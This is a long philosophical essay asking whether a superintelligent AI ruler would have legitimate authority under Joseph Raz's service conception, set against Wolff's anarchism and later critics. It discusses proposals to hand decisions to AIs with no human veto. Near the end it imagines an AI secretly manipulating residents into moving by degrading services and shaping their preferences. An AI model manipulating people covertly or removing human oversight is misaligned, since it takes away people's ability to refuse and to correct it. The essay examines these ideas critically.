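# The Service Conception of Authority and the Case for Obeying a Superintelligent Ruler

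## The case for obeying a wiser ruler, and the terms it needs

The service conception of authority is a theory of when one person or institution has the right to tell others what to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and most later writers on the subject start from it or argue against it. It holds that authority exists for the sake of the people under it. A ruler has the right to be obeyed when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by working everything out alone. Raz was writing about governments, courts and officials, but his test does not require the ruler to be human. An artificial intelligence that judged far better than any person would seem to pass it easily. If it does, it has a right to be obeyed simply because it is wiser.

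In a hypothetical town on a river delta, an AI has forecast the floods and planned the evacuations for thirty years, and its record is close to perfect. One spring it orders all four thousand residents to resettle permanently on higher ground by October. It gives its reasons, but nobody in the town can follow the modelling behind them. Most people accept that the AI is probably right. At a public meeting, an old boatbuilder says that he accepts it too, but that he is staying. His neighbours tell him he is being foolish, and he agrees that he may be. He asks whether he is also doing something wrong, because he doesn't know whether the order binds him or is only very good advice.

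### Advice, power and authority

The neighbours are treating the AI as they would treat a good doctor. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe that she has pneumonia. This is theoretical authority, expertise that gives others reason to believe what the expert says without giving the expert a right to command. Practical authority is the power to give others a duty to act by telling them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes the two by the kind of reason each supplies, a reason for belief in the doctor's case and a reason for action in the lawmaker's. The boatbuilder accepts the AI's expertise about floods but disputes its power to change his duties.

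In this literature, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of a response. Raz gave the example of hunger, which counts in favour of eating. People can have reasons they don't know about. If a glass of water is poisoned, the person lifting it has a reason to put it down, even if she doesn't know about the poison. The argument depends on this point because it allows someone else to judge a person's reasons better than she does.

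When a practical authority issues a directive (a command, rule or order), it creates a duty that comes from who issued the directive and not from the merits of what it requires. Philosophers call such a duty a content-independent reason. If the legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, a driver has a duty to keep to 55, and had it chosen 50, she would have a duty to keep to 50. People may comply from any motive, so a resident who moves out of the delta because she hates the damp has fully complied with the order to leave.

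A government that claims authority and is generally obeyed has de facto authority, whether or not it has legitimate authority, which is the kind that someone really has. Sociologists in the line of Max Weber often call any ruler "legitimate" whom the ruled accept as such, but philosophers would count that as de facto authority only. So if nearly everyone in the delta packs up when the AI tells them to, that answers the sociological question but not the boatbuilder's.

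Power differs from both. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that one agent very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could do otherwise, and is not under a third agent's effective control. He thinks that AI systems increasingly meet that description and that chatbots built on language models already exercise power over their users. Power can also be exercised without commands. Lazar describes computer systems that steer people by making the unwanted act impossible, as when software blocks a user from copying a file. An AI that shut off the delta's electricity and drinking water would empty the town without giving an order or creating a duty to leave.

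There remains an ambiguity in the phrase "right to rule", and an argument can easily prove one sense of it and then claim another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three things that a ruler might have:

- A liberty to coerce. The ruler does no wrong in issuing its order and enforcing it. The AI may send buses and police to the delta, but the boatbuilder does no wrong either if he hides in his attic.
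- A power to impose duties. Once the order stands, the boatbuilder has a duty to go, and a duty not to obstruct the buses.
- A right to rule in the full sense. The ruler has the liberty and the power, and also a claim against its subjects, so that they owe it their compliance.

Showing that the world would go better with a machine in charge might establish that the machine is at liberty to coerce people. But the boatbuilder's question is whether it has the power to impose duties on them, and a case for AI government must establish at least that power.

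### An adviser and a ruler

Superintelligence here means an artificial system whose judgement exceeds that of any person on nearly every matter. A superintelligent adviser would answer questions, publish forecasts and recommend moving the town, but leave the decision to whoever already had the power to make it. A superintelligent ruler would also issue binding directives to people. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a study of generative AI in lawmaking, lists the capacity to issue directives as a requirement for authority, in addition to Raz's conditions. This addition is useful because a system that only makes recommendations, however wise, does not try to bind anyone.

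Courts already enforce this distinction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, provided they received warnings about its opacity and limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes the ruling to mean that the program could inform a sentence but not determine it. He adds that the distinction is easy to maintain when the gap in ability is modest, as it was here, since later research found COMPAS no more accurate than untrained volunteers. A judge can look at a poor score and disagree with it. But a system that is right nearly every time, for reasons no judge can follow, might in practice become the ruler while still being called an adviser, though at first it would gain only power and de facto authority.

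Rost defines superintelligent authority more narrowly than the term is used here. His AI has a constitutional mandate limited to a stated domain, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and the arrangement lapses unless they renew it at intervals. The argument below has no such limits, because if wisdom gives the right to command, that right extends as far as the wisdom does.

No AI system fits the definition as of October 2026. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published that June, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), noted that current models still hallucinated, struggled with long tasks and lacked stable preferences, though he expected rapid progress to fix these problems.

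### The argument

With those terms fixed, the case for obeying the machine is short.

1. Authority is legitimate when people conform better to their own reasons by following it than by judging for themselves.
2. A superintelligent ruler that aimed to serve people would judge those reasons better than they do.
3. So people would conform better to their own reasons by following its directives.
4. So the ruler has legitimate authority over them, and they must obey.

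Step 1 compresses what Raz called the normal justification thesis. He added two more theses, that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the subjects, and that a legitimate directive replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Step 2 makes a large assumption with the words "aimed to serve people". Engineers do not yet know how to guarantee that a very capable AI will pursue the goals its makers intend, which is the alignment problem, and Rost remarks that if nobody solves it, the theory of how to govern with such a machine is moot. The argument assumes a solution in order to reach the philosophical question. Step 3 does not quite follow from step 2, since a ruler could judge perfectly and still issue orders that people misunderstand or cannot carry out, though a ruler this able would presumably take that into account.

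Other theories of authority would reject the argument from the start. On a consent theory, such as John Locke's or the contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons's, nobody is by nature under another's command, so the residents of the delta owe the AI obedience only if they have agreed to its rule. Its record gives them a good reason to agree, but they have no duty to obey until they do. Functionalist theories don't require consent, but they do require that the ruler's government be necessary for some morally urgent end, such as peace or basic justice. An AI that ran the country somewhat better than a tolerable human government would have difficulty meeting that requirement. Raz's test only compares how well the subject does by following the ruler with how well he does alone. Because this test measures superior judgement, his theory, more than its rivals, appears to give authority to the wise.

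The test also applies person by person and subject by subject. If a bridge engineer knows more about bridges than the ministry that regulates them, the ministry's authority over her on that subject is doubtful, even though it binds the rest of the public. Under this test, human governments therefore have authority over only some people on some subjects, much less than they claim. Raz's readers have often found the standard too demanding for real states, but a superintelligent ruler would meet it for almost every person and subject.

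### Where the objections fall

Most critics dispute step 1, the claim that authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people conform better to their own reasons. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that no rational adult may hand over the duty to decide what is right, so no ruler, however good, could have authority. Raz built his theory partly as an answer to Wolff. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003), found the test inadequate for political authorities, where citizens may be entitled to a say however well someone else would choose. Stephen Darwall objected that a duty to obey requires a relationship in which one party can hold the other to account, and that being right about a person's reasons does not create one. Raz himself came to hold that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, which makes step 1 incomplete by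 his own standards.

Kenneth Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007) raises another objection, to the move from step 3 to step 4. The boatbuilder may do better by following the AI, but that shows only that staying is unwise. To show that the boatbuilder has a duty to obey, the argument has to explain what the AI's order adds to its forecast.

A different doubt about step 3 concerns what following should mean. Some philosophers think a person should weigh an expert's verdict along with their own evidence, even if the verdict deserves far more weight. If they are right, a person could benefit fully from the machine's wisdom without ever treating its verdicts as binding.

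It is also unclear how anybody would know that step 2 is true of the ruler they actually have. Raz required that subjects be able to form a reliable belief that an authority is legitimate, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021), bases a criticism of the whole theory on that requirement. Superintelligence makes the difficulty worse. Subjects can confirm from the river that thirty years of flood warnings were correct, but a ruler's directives also depend on how much a way of life is worth against a risk of drowning, and subjects cannot check that judgment by measuring anything.

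### Who has come near it

Hugo Cyr's 2019 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, apply Raz's theory to government by AI. Cyr adopts the normal justification thesis "for the sake of the argument" and treats directives as useful shortcuts that solve coordination problems and spare people the labour of full deliberation. He then argues against each part of the theory.

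If a directive replaces the reasons behind it, citizens seem not to be entitled to examine those reasons, yet procedural fairness may require the state to explain an algorithm's decision to the person it affects. If directives should rest on the subjects' own reasons, a system with wrongly coded rules, biased training data or spurious correlations will fail to meet that requirement. Cyr's examples include a prediction based on public assistance records, which omit families who rely on private insurance. Cyr's last objections concern the justification itself. Relying on automation erodes people's skills and attention, and for some decisions, being correct matters less than making them ourselves, having a responsible moral agent make them, or deliberating in a way that takes their meaning seriously.

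Cyr's objections about biased data and bad code apply to the systems he was writing about, but a superintelligent ruler would by definition make few such mistakes. The loss of human skill would probably get worse as the machine improved, because people would have fewer occasions to practise. His point that some decisions have to be ours does not depend on error rates. However, Cyr thinks that issues fall into one kind or the other because people ascribe that status to them, not by nature, and people disagree. The neighbours see the move as a question of flood safety, while the boatbuilder sees it as a question of how the town will live.

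In a personal guest post published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2026, Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, because AIs could surpass humans in virtue, intellect and speed. He would first require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, skill at philosophy, coherent preferences, a willingness to revise their values, great cognitive superiority, and a record of good decisions at lower stakes. Once those conditions hold, he does not want humans to keep a veto, just as he would not let a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. He expects the handoff to involve control over the legal system at some point, so the AIs would rule and not merely advise. On the Forethought podcast he discussed several political forms the handoff might take, including an elected "President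 Claude".

This supplies most of what step 2 needs, and one passage comes close to step 1 as well. Adelstein writes that if further reflection would lead a person to pursue some aim, she already has a reason to pursue it, just as someone about to drink poison has a reason to stop. That would connect an AI's superior moral insight to the reasons of the people it governs. But he never cites Raz or claims that anyone has a duty to obey. He argues about who should have control, which supports at most a liberty to rule. His aims also fit poorly with the service conception. He expects a wise AI to act for wild animals and digital minds against the wishes of most people, and its directives would pass Raz's test only if those people already had reason to do what it demanded of them. Some moral views imply that they do, but Adelstein would have to argue for those views before concluding that the boatbuilder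 must go.

Rost, too, stops short of a defence. He calls the service conception the most promising path to legitimacy for AI government, because subjects can judge the authority by its results without understanding its reasoning. But he doubts that they could assess those results independently if the authority were radically more capable than they are. He also reports that no established literature deals directly with even his limited version of superintelligent authority. No one appears to have published a full defence of the four steps from Raz's test to a duty to obey a machine.

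## 1970 to 1986: Wolff's argument against authority and Raz's answer

Anyone who wants to defend the four steps first has to answer Wolff (1970). In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, the opening chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, he argued that nobody has a right to the obedience of an adult who can reason, and so no ruler could have legitimate authority. He was writing about states, but his argument does not depend on the ruler being human or on how good its judgment is. If he was right, the boatbuilder has no duty to leave the delta, even if the AI is right about the river.

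### Authority against autonomy

Wolff defined authority as the right to command and, with it, the right to be obeyed. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no right to the wallet, so nobody would accuse the victim of cheating if he kept some of the money back. Persuasion isn't authority either. A friend who convinces a man that he ought to visit his father has only made him aware of a duty he already had. To obey is to do what someone says because that person says it, and a citizen with a duty to obey would owe it to whoever gave the order. Wolff therefore thought that much of what looks like obedience is something else. A citizen who complies with a new law because he judges it wise has accepted an argument.

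Wolff's account of autonomy starts from responsibility. People are responsible for their acts because they can choose them. Because they can also reason about their choices, they have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for them, which involves finding out the facts, examining their own motives, predicting results and criticising principles. A person who does this may still act wrongly, but he has met the obligation if he has tried to find out what is right. Following Kant, Wolff called such a person autonomous because he submits only to laws he has made for himself.

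Authority and autonomy, so defined, conflict. An authority requires people to act because it told them to. An autonomous person may do what someone else tells him, but never for that reason, since he would then be letting someone else make the final decision. So he will deny that he has a duty to obey the laws simply because they are the laws. Wolff concluded that if everyone has a continuing obligation to be as autonomous as possible, then no state has subjects who are morally obliged to obey its commands. This view of what people owe their governments is called philosophical anarchism, and someone can hold it without wanting to abolish any government.

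Wolff's anarchist can be quite law-abiding. Wolff compared him to an American on holiday in Britain, who complies with British laws out of prudence and a regard for order without feeling that they are his. The anarchist sees his own country's laws the same way. On a sinking ship, he may do what the captain says about the lifeboats because everyone else is doing so and confusion would be dangerous. But he would follow an ordinary passenger for the same reason if the crowd were listening to the passenger instead, so he is not recognising the captain's authority. The boatbuilder could leave the delta for similar reasons. Once his neighbours have gone and the clinic and the ferry have closed, he may decide that staying makes no sense, but the AI's order would matter to him only because it caused the others to leave.

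Wolff also limited what an autonomous person may take from an expert. He may learn about his obligations as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by hearing an argument and seeing that it is valid, but not as people learn from an explorer, by believing reports of places they cannot see for themselves. This limit would exclude much more with a superintelligence than it did with the experts of 1970, because on most hard questions the system would be like the explorer, knowing things that it could not get anyone else to see. When deciding what he ought to do, Wolff's autonomous person would have to set aside much of what made the system worth consulting. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, an article forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, describes a parallel objection to relying on other people's word about morality. If everyone has a duty to form their own moral beliefs,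 then nobody has a right to be believed about moral matters. Both objections apply to the AI's order to leave the delta, which contains a command and a moral verdict about what the residents' way of life is worth.

One of Wolff's own examples weakens his argument. A patient who commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes gives up his autonomy where his health is concerned. Wolff thought this could be reasonable, and even wondered whether it was ever reasonable to do otherwise in a world of technical expertise. But if it is reasonable, other considerations can outweigh the obligation to be autonomous, and its conflict with authority shows only that there is a reason against accepting authority. To prove that legitimate authority is impossible, Wolff needs an obligation that can never be outweighed. He could answer that the patient acts reasonably without having any duty to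 obey the doctor. That is true of most patients, but it doesn't explain why a reasonable surrender of judgement could never become a duty.

### Reasons about other reasons

Raz thought that Wolff's picture of acting on one's own judgement was too simple. He set out his alternative in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999; first published in 1975). A first-order reason counts for or against doing something. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and a heavy bag is a reason not to. When first-order reasons conflict, one should act on the stronger ones. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or to refrain from acting, on some other reason.

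Raz gives the example of Ann, who comes home exhausted to find that a friend has offered her an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She refuses without working out whether the investment is a bad one, because she thinks she is too tired to judge it well and so should not act tonight on any view she might form of its merits. Her tiredness is an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It does not make the investment any worse, so it should not be weighed alongside the expected return and the risk. It is a reason not to decide by weighing them at all this evening. Raz therefore held that when an exclusionary reason conflicts with a first-order reason that it covers, the exclusionary reason always prevails, however strong the first-order reason is.

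He thought that orders work the same way. A soldier called Jeremy is ordered to take a local tradesman's van, and a friend gives him good arguments for refusing. Jeremy admits that his friend may have a case, but says that it isn't up to him to decide. He could not say this if the order were only one weighty consideration among others, because he would then have to judge whether his friend's arguments outweighed it. Raz analysed a valid order as both a first-order reason to do the act and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against it. His early name for this combination was a "protected reason", the term Craig (2009) uses in *Raz and His Critics*, a defence of the theory. In his later work, Raz usually called it a "pre-emptive reason".

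An exclusionary reason excludes only some other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose authority extends only to what employees do at work. Her instruction may exclude an employee's reason that another method would be more efficient, but not his reason that the task is dangerous or immoral. Raz also held that an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on the excluded considerations, so a person may still think about them. In Craig's stricter summary, protected reasons stop the subject from considering the excluded reasons at all. On Raz's version, the boatbuilder could spend the whole summer checking the flood maps, publish his criticisms and campaign to have the order withdrawn without disobeying it, as long as he was gone by October.

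In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz used this idea to explain what he thought Wolff got wrong. He agreed with Wolff that people have a right and a duty to act on their own judgement of what they ought to do, all things considered. But he thought Wolff confused this with the principle that people should always do what the first-order reasons favour on balance, which would rule out exclusionary reasons altogether. Ann follows the first principle but breaks the second. She acts on her own judgement of what she ought to do, and that judgement takes into account that she is a poor judge of investments tonight.

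### The arbitrator

Ann's case involves no authority, since nobody has told her to do anything. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz extended his account from reasons to rulers, using the example of an arbitrator to whom two people refer a dispute. Suppose the two are neighbours on a hillside who cannot agree on who should pay to rebuild a collapsed wall. They agree to abide by the arbitrator's decision, and he rules that the uphill neighbour must pay two thirds of the cost.

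The ruling gives each neighbour a new reason to pay a certain share. The arbitrator was supposed to base the ruling on the reasons they already had, such as whose drain leaked, what the deeds say about the wall and who let the ivy grow, and to sum these up. So once he has ruled, the uphill neighbour can't refuse to pay on the ground that the ivy did most of the damage. The arbitrator had to consider the ivy, and the neighbours went to him to stop arguing about it. Raz allowed that they could ignore a ruling if the arbitrator had taken a bribe or was drunk when he considered the case, or if important new evidence turned up. The uphill neighbour can establish any of these without going back over the arguments that the ruling settled.

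Raz generalised the example into three theses, which make up the service conception.

The dependence thesis holds that authoritative directives should rest on reasons that already apply independently to their subjects and bear on what they should do in the circumstances. It is a standard for how authorities should decide, which real authorities often fail to meet. It does not require a ruler to promote its subjects' interests. A general may order soldiers into danger to defend their country because the soldiers themselves have reason to defend it. Likewise, the arbitrator may make the uphill neighbour worse off because the neighbour has reason to pay what is fair.

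According to the normal justification thesis, the normal way to establish that one person has authority over another is to show that the subject is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him, apart from the other's directives, if he accepts those directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow the reasons directly. Each neighbour on the hillside has an incentive to notice the other's drain and overlook his own ivy, so each will probably come closer to paying a fair share if he does what the arbitrator says. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, states the thesis in nearly the same way before arguing that it supplies the wrong kind of reason for authority.

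Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, the fact that a legitimate authority requires an act is a reason to do it. This reason should exclude and replace the reasons that the authority had to take into account, rather than be added to them. Raz thought that someone who added the ruling to the original considerations would count the leaking drain twice, once on its own and once as part of the ruling that already reflected it.

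A directive can therefore bind people even when it is wrong. If the ruling bound the neighbours only when it was correct, they would have to settle the dispute themselves to find out whether they had to accept it, and the arbitrator would be no use to them. Raz left open whether a directive still binds when the mistake is clear, but he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they repeat the whole sum. But if exactly one of the thirty is a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, although the error may be tiny. A person who rejects only clear mistakes does not have to redo the authority's work. People under a superintelligent ruler could certainly follow it into great mistakes without knowing. It is less obvious how many of its mistakes would look clear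 to them, or how often something that looked like a clear mistake would turn out to be one.

### What the test compares

The word "normal" in Raz's thesis refers to the standard way of showing that a claim to authority is sound. Many governments have defended their power by appeal to God, birth or tradition, but Raz did not think that common practice determined what justifies authority. He allowed for other justifications but regarded them as secondary. For example, a person might accept the rulings of village elders partly to express that he belongs to the village.

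The word also signals that passing the test may not be enough. Egoumenides, in *Philosophical Anarchism and Political Obligation*, emphasises a passage in which Raz recognises that a complete justification of authority must give valid reasons for accepting it and show that reasons against accepting it do not defeat them. One reason against is the intrinsic value of running one's own life by one's own lights. Raz later made this an explicit condition on legitimacy, but in 1986 he treated it as a consideration that might or might not outweigh the reasons for accepting authority.

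Raz compared two things that the same subject might do, rather than the ruler's judgement with the subject's. The subject might accept the directives as binding and try to follow them, or he might look at the reasons that apply to him and try to follow those. The outcome of each depends on the subject as well as the ruler, so an AI whose wise orders were so unwelcome that people carried them out badly would fail the test. The subject's own judgement might also be poor and still be good enough on a matter where little was at stake.

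A ruler could be right more often than its subjects and still serve them worse if its rare errors were catastrophic. "Better" is therefore sensibly read as taking into account how much the reasons matter, so that one decision that floods a village counts for more than a thousand good decisions about bus timetables.

The comparison leaves out two alternatives. One is to treat the ruler's directives as evidence and weigh them, which became the subject of a separate dispute. The other is to live under a different arrangement. Leipold (2016), in *Political Anarchism and Raz's Theory of Authority*, argues that leaving out this second alternative affects the use of Raz's theory against philosophical anarchists. A philosophical anarchist denies only that the state has authority, while a political anarchist thinks that people would do better without a state. If political anarchists are right, a lone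 citizen's doing better by following the state than by relying on herself does not show that the state serves her well, because she could have done better still in a society organised differently. In the delta, a town council that used the same forecasts and made its own decisions would compare much better with a superintelligence than the boatbuilder does alone with his tide tables.

### How obedience can be reasonable

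Raz's test lets him explain how a person can obey and still be thinking. In Craig's summary, an authority mediates between people's reasons and their actions. A subject who follows a directive is still responding to his own reasons, but indirectly, because he has good grounds to believe that the directive reflects them more accurately than his own reckoning would. He uses his judgement to decide whom to follow rather than what to do.

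People can often answer the second of these questions when they can't answer the first. A walker in fog on a mountain may not know which way the path goes but know that the woman in front has guided parties over it for twenty years. If she tells him to turn left, he understands why he should follow her, even though he couldn't say why left is the right way. Wolff would say that the walker has forfeited his autonomy until the fog lifts. Raz would say that a walker who insisted on deciding each turn himself would be worse at governing himself, because he would be ignoring the fact that he was lost, which was the most important thing he knew.

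The example of the guide also shows which judgements the subject still has to make. He has to notice if she begins to stagger, or if she starts giving orders about dinner after the party has left the mountain. He also has to decide whether to hire her again, and he remains responsible for all these judgements. Wolff insisted that a man who submits to another's will is still responsible for what he does, and nothing in Raz's theory contradicts this.

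### The ruler on the delta

The AI that ordered four thousand people to higher ground does well on all three theses.

Under the dependence thesis, the AI ought to base its decisions on reasons the residents already have. These include the danger to their lives, the graves in the churchyard, the value of a working harbour, and what they owe to the rescue crews who would have to save them in a flood. The AI knows more than anyone about the danger, and by stipulation it also understands the other reasons well and aims to act on them. It can take into account reasons the residents don't know they have, as in the case of the poisoned water. It may also order something that hurts a particular resident, provided he has reason to accept the loss for the sake of the rest.

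The normal justification thesis then requires the comparison for each person. The boatbuilder can accept the order and pack his tools, or he can study the river and decide for himself. Thirty years of accurate forecasts suggest that he would do much better by accepting. He may protest that he can judge better than any machine whether his life on the delta is worth the risk. If he is right, the AI lacks authority over him on that point. But he is unlikely to be right very often, because the ruler is superintelligent by definition.

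If the AI passes, the pre-emption thesis implies that he can't stay on the ground that his house stands on stilts, that he can swim, or that the last big flood missed his street, because the AI already had to consider these reasons. He may still rely on considerations outside the scope of its authority, but that scope could be much wider than an arbitrator's or a manager's, which is limited by their competence or their office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Raz held that states claim their laws pre-empt every reason a citizen has, except where the law itself provides otherwise. Raz thought that no state could live up to this claim. An AI with better judgement than everyone on almost everything might nearly do so, because its orders would pre-empt people's reasons wherever it was competent.

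Nobody has asked the residents whether they want the AI to govern them. Raz built his theory to work without agreement, and the normal justification thesis doesn't mention it. This holds even in the arbitrator's case, where the neighbours' advance agreement may seem to be why the ruling binds them. Raz thereby avoids a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to David Hume. Some defenders of government had held that people consent to its rule by continuing to live in its territory. Hume compared the citizen to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who stays only because the alternative is to jump into the sea. Nobody could take his staying as consent to the captain. The boatbuilder, who was born on the delta before the AI arrived, is in much the same position. Raz's test doesn't depend on whether he consented, or on whether the town voted for the AI, a ministry installed it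 or a contractor left it running.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz called his account thin and acknowledged that many people had found it implausible. The thinness is mostly harmless for human governments, because few come close to passing the theory's test, but it would matter in practice with a superintelligent ruler. The only barrier left in the 1986 theory is the requirement that no reason against accepting the authority should defeat the case for it. That requirement does not reinstate consent or elections, and only allows someone to argue that they matter enough to defeat that case.

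### Does the reply defeat Wolff?

Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, notes that Raz mostly did not present his theory as a reply to Wolff. According to Gur, where their arguments overlap, Raz does not dispute the moral importance Wolff gives to autonomy, but he denies that authority is incompatible with it.

Gur distinguishes two kinds of anarchist. An a priori anarchist such as Wolff holds that the idea of justified authority is morally unsound, whatever a government may be like. An a posteriori anarchist thinks that the arguments offered so far for a duty to obey the law fail. Raz rejected the a priori position, but Gur thinks he can count as a moderate a posteriori anarchist, since he doubted that anyone has a general duty to obey everything in a legal system. To refute Wolff, therefore, Raz needs only one possible case of a ruler whose directives bind an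 autonomous person, and doesn't have to show that any existing state is legitimate. The superintelligent ruler is about as favourable a case as anyone could construct, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that nobody has built one.

Raz's reply depends on exclusionary reasons, which he called the "central new idea" of his 1975 book, as Moore notes in *Requiem for a Concept*. Critics have attacked them from the start. Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that they are never needed in deliberation. Someone sympathetic to that claim could redescribe Ann's evening without them. Her tiredness makes her impressions of the investment unreliable, so she should give those impressions little weight, and with little to go on she should refuse. If every case can be redescribed like this, Raz loses the distinction between acting on one's judgement all things considered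 and acting on the balance of first-order reasons, and he also loses his diagnosis of Wolff's mistake, which depends on that distinction.

However, Wolff's argument would not automatically succeed. Some theorists treat a directive as an especially heavy first-order reason that outweighs competing reasons without excluding them. A boatbuilder who gave the AI's order that much weight would nearly always comply, but he would be acting on his own judgement each time. He would resemble the passenger on Wolff's sinking ship, except that he gives weight to the AI's order for its accuracy, while the passenger follows the captain because the crowd does. Wolff would accept this but would not call it obedience.

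Wolff also conceded that people may have good reason to do what a government commands, for instance because they were already obligated to do it. If an authority only helps people act on reasons they already had, he could say that Raz has described a useful government but not a legitimate one. The problem persists in recent legal philosophy, as in *How to Be an Anarchist Without Really Trying* (Levenbook, 2025), which reviews an article by Kenneth Ehrenberg on the theories of law that commit their holders to something like Wolff's conclusion. Levenbook observes that anyone who credits law with a force of its own would have to argue that when a law picks out a solution to an existing problem, its force doesn't come from people's prior reason to solve the problem. She thinks most of her colleagues are poorly equipped to argue this.

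On Raz's view, a directive's force comes from prior reasons, but the directive can still change what people must do. Similarly, someone who promises to come at six has a duty to come at six that he would not otherwise have had, even if the duty ultimately rests on general reasons for keeping one's word. If the AI passes Raz's test, the boatbuilder must be out by October because it said October, and if it had said December, he would have had until December. This meets Wolff's definition of obedience as doing what someone says because they say it, but not his further stipulation that the duty is owed to the one who commands. Raz's three theses don't explain why the boatbuilder would wrong the AI by staying, as opposed to failing to act on his own reasons.

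Gur takes a position between the two, arguing that even if the service conception meets the anarchist challenge, it does not entirely dissolve the tension between authority and autonomy. One aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. The walker, fairly clearly, gives up deciding at each turn and in return gets to where he had decided to go. This is a good exchange, and it refutes Wolff's claim that authority and autonomy can never be reconciled, especially since Wolff had already allowed the patient to make a similar one.

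But whether a bargain is good depends partly on how much a person gives up. The walker gives up an afternoon's decisions, and Wolff's patient keeps control of everything except his treatment. Someone who followed a superintelligent ruler on every matter where it judged better would decide that the ruler was worth following, and then make very few other important decisions. Gur connects the puzzle with the work of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger on an experimenter's orders. Milgram thought that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority was that people stopped feeling responsible. The shift in judgement that Raz describes protects against this only while people keep judging whom to follow. A resident of the delta who was twenty when the AI arrived and is now fifty may have gone thirty years without asking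 himself whether to follow it.

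## 1986 onwards: what a ruler's commands add to its advice

Raz's test compares obeying a ruler with working things out alone. But people with access to a superintelligence would seldom have to work things out alone, even if it had no right to command them. Suppose the AI on the delta were only an adviser that the boatbuilder could consult whenever he liked. If he would do nearly as well with its advice as he would by obeying it, little would justify the order.

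Someone who consults an expert before deciding is still trying to follow his own reasons, with better information. Good advice therefore makes Raz's test harder for any ruler to pass, because obedience must serve those reasons better than a well-advised decision would. An AI wise enough to pass the test easily as a ruler is also wise enough to give such advice.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz listed five ways an authority can pass his test of legitimacy. It may be wiser than its subjects. It may have a steadier will, less open to bias, weakness and temptation. Its subjects may defeat their purposes by pursuing them directly, and do better by aiming at something else. Deciding for themselves may take more time or cause more worry than it is worth. Finally, the authority may be able to achieve things its subjects have reason to achieve but cannot achieve separately, for example by coordinating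 them.

### What an adviser can do

A wise adviser can pass on its conclusions to people who could not follow its reasoning, as doctors do. Some people will ignore good advice, but some will ignore good orders too. Raz's test supposes that the subject accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them, so a fair comparison should suppose that the adviser's client believes the advice and tries to follow it. Wisdom alone then gives the ruler no advantage over an adviser. Nor does saving people effort, since "leave by October" takes no longer to read as a recommendation than as an order.

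Weakness of will is a different problem, because a man who drinks too much usually knows it, and better information will not help him. An order helps only if he is readier to obey it than to keep his own resolutions. A ruler could also take the bottle away or fine him for opening it, but that would be an exercise of power, and it would work whether or not he had a duty to obey. An adviser could do some of the same things at his request, such as keeping the cupboard locked until morning. The ruler's remaining advantage is that the drinker can't dismiss it at midnight. That gives a person who can't trust himself at midnight a reason to hand someone the key, but it doesn't show that the wisest person in town already has a right to it.

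Apart from coordination, Raz's one remaining ground for authority is the indirect strategy. Rocchè (2026), in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, compares it with an argument by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that some theories of how to live imply that people should not try to apply them. In one of his cases, a woman stranded in the desert never does anything that she believes will be worse for herself, and she cannot deceive anyone. A passing stranger might rescue her for a large reward. But he can see that she would have no motive to pay it once she was home, so he leaves her there. She would have been better off as the kind of person who keeps such a promise even at her own expense.

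Parfit made a similar point about consequentialism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best outcome. On that theory, a mother acts wrongly if she helps her own child when she could have done more good for a stranger. But it would be worse overall if she lost the love that made her do it, so Parfit called her act blameless wrongdoing. Rocchè sees the same structure in Raz. The soldier ordered to take the van will sometimes do the wrong thing by obeying, but obeying lets him do better on the whole.

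The two kinds of theory feel different to the people who follow them. Parfit's consequentialist stops trying to maximise the good at every turn, which is an unnatural way of deciding, and acts on natural motives such as love. Raz's subject knowingly gives up the natural habit of judging each case on its merits for the less natural one of following an order that she may think mistaken. Rocchè suggests that this makes the rule of law mentally demanding, but he offers this as a hypothesis without evidence and grants that obedience can be all too easy.

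Another difference, which matters more for a superintelligence, is that Parfit's theories can work in secret. He thought that consequentialism might do most good if an enlightened few believed it and kept it from everyone else, an arrangement that the philosopher Bernard Williams mocked as "Government House" utilitarianism. An AI adviser could also work in secret. It might get the delta's children to grow fond of the hills, praise the right people and let the ferry timetable deteriorate until the residents moved of their own accord. Raz held that a reason to do something is a reason to conform to it, and that a person's motive for conforming usually matters less. By that measure, the residents would do as well as if they had obeyed an order. But the AI would not have exercised authority over them, and they would have had no chance to refuse. An order at least tells the boatbuilder openly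 what the AI wants him to do, so he can argue with it. This is an advantage of commanding over some kinds of advising, although Raz did not list it.

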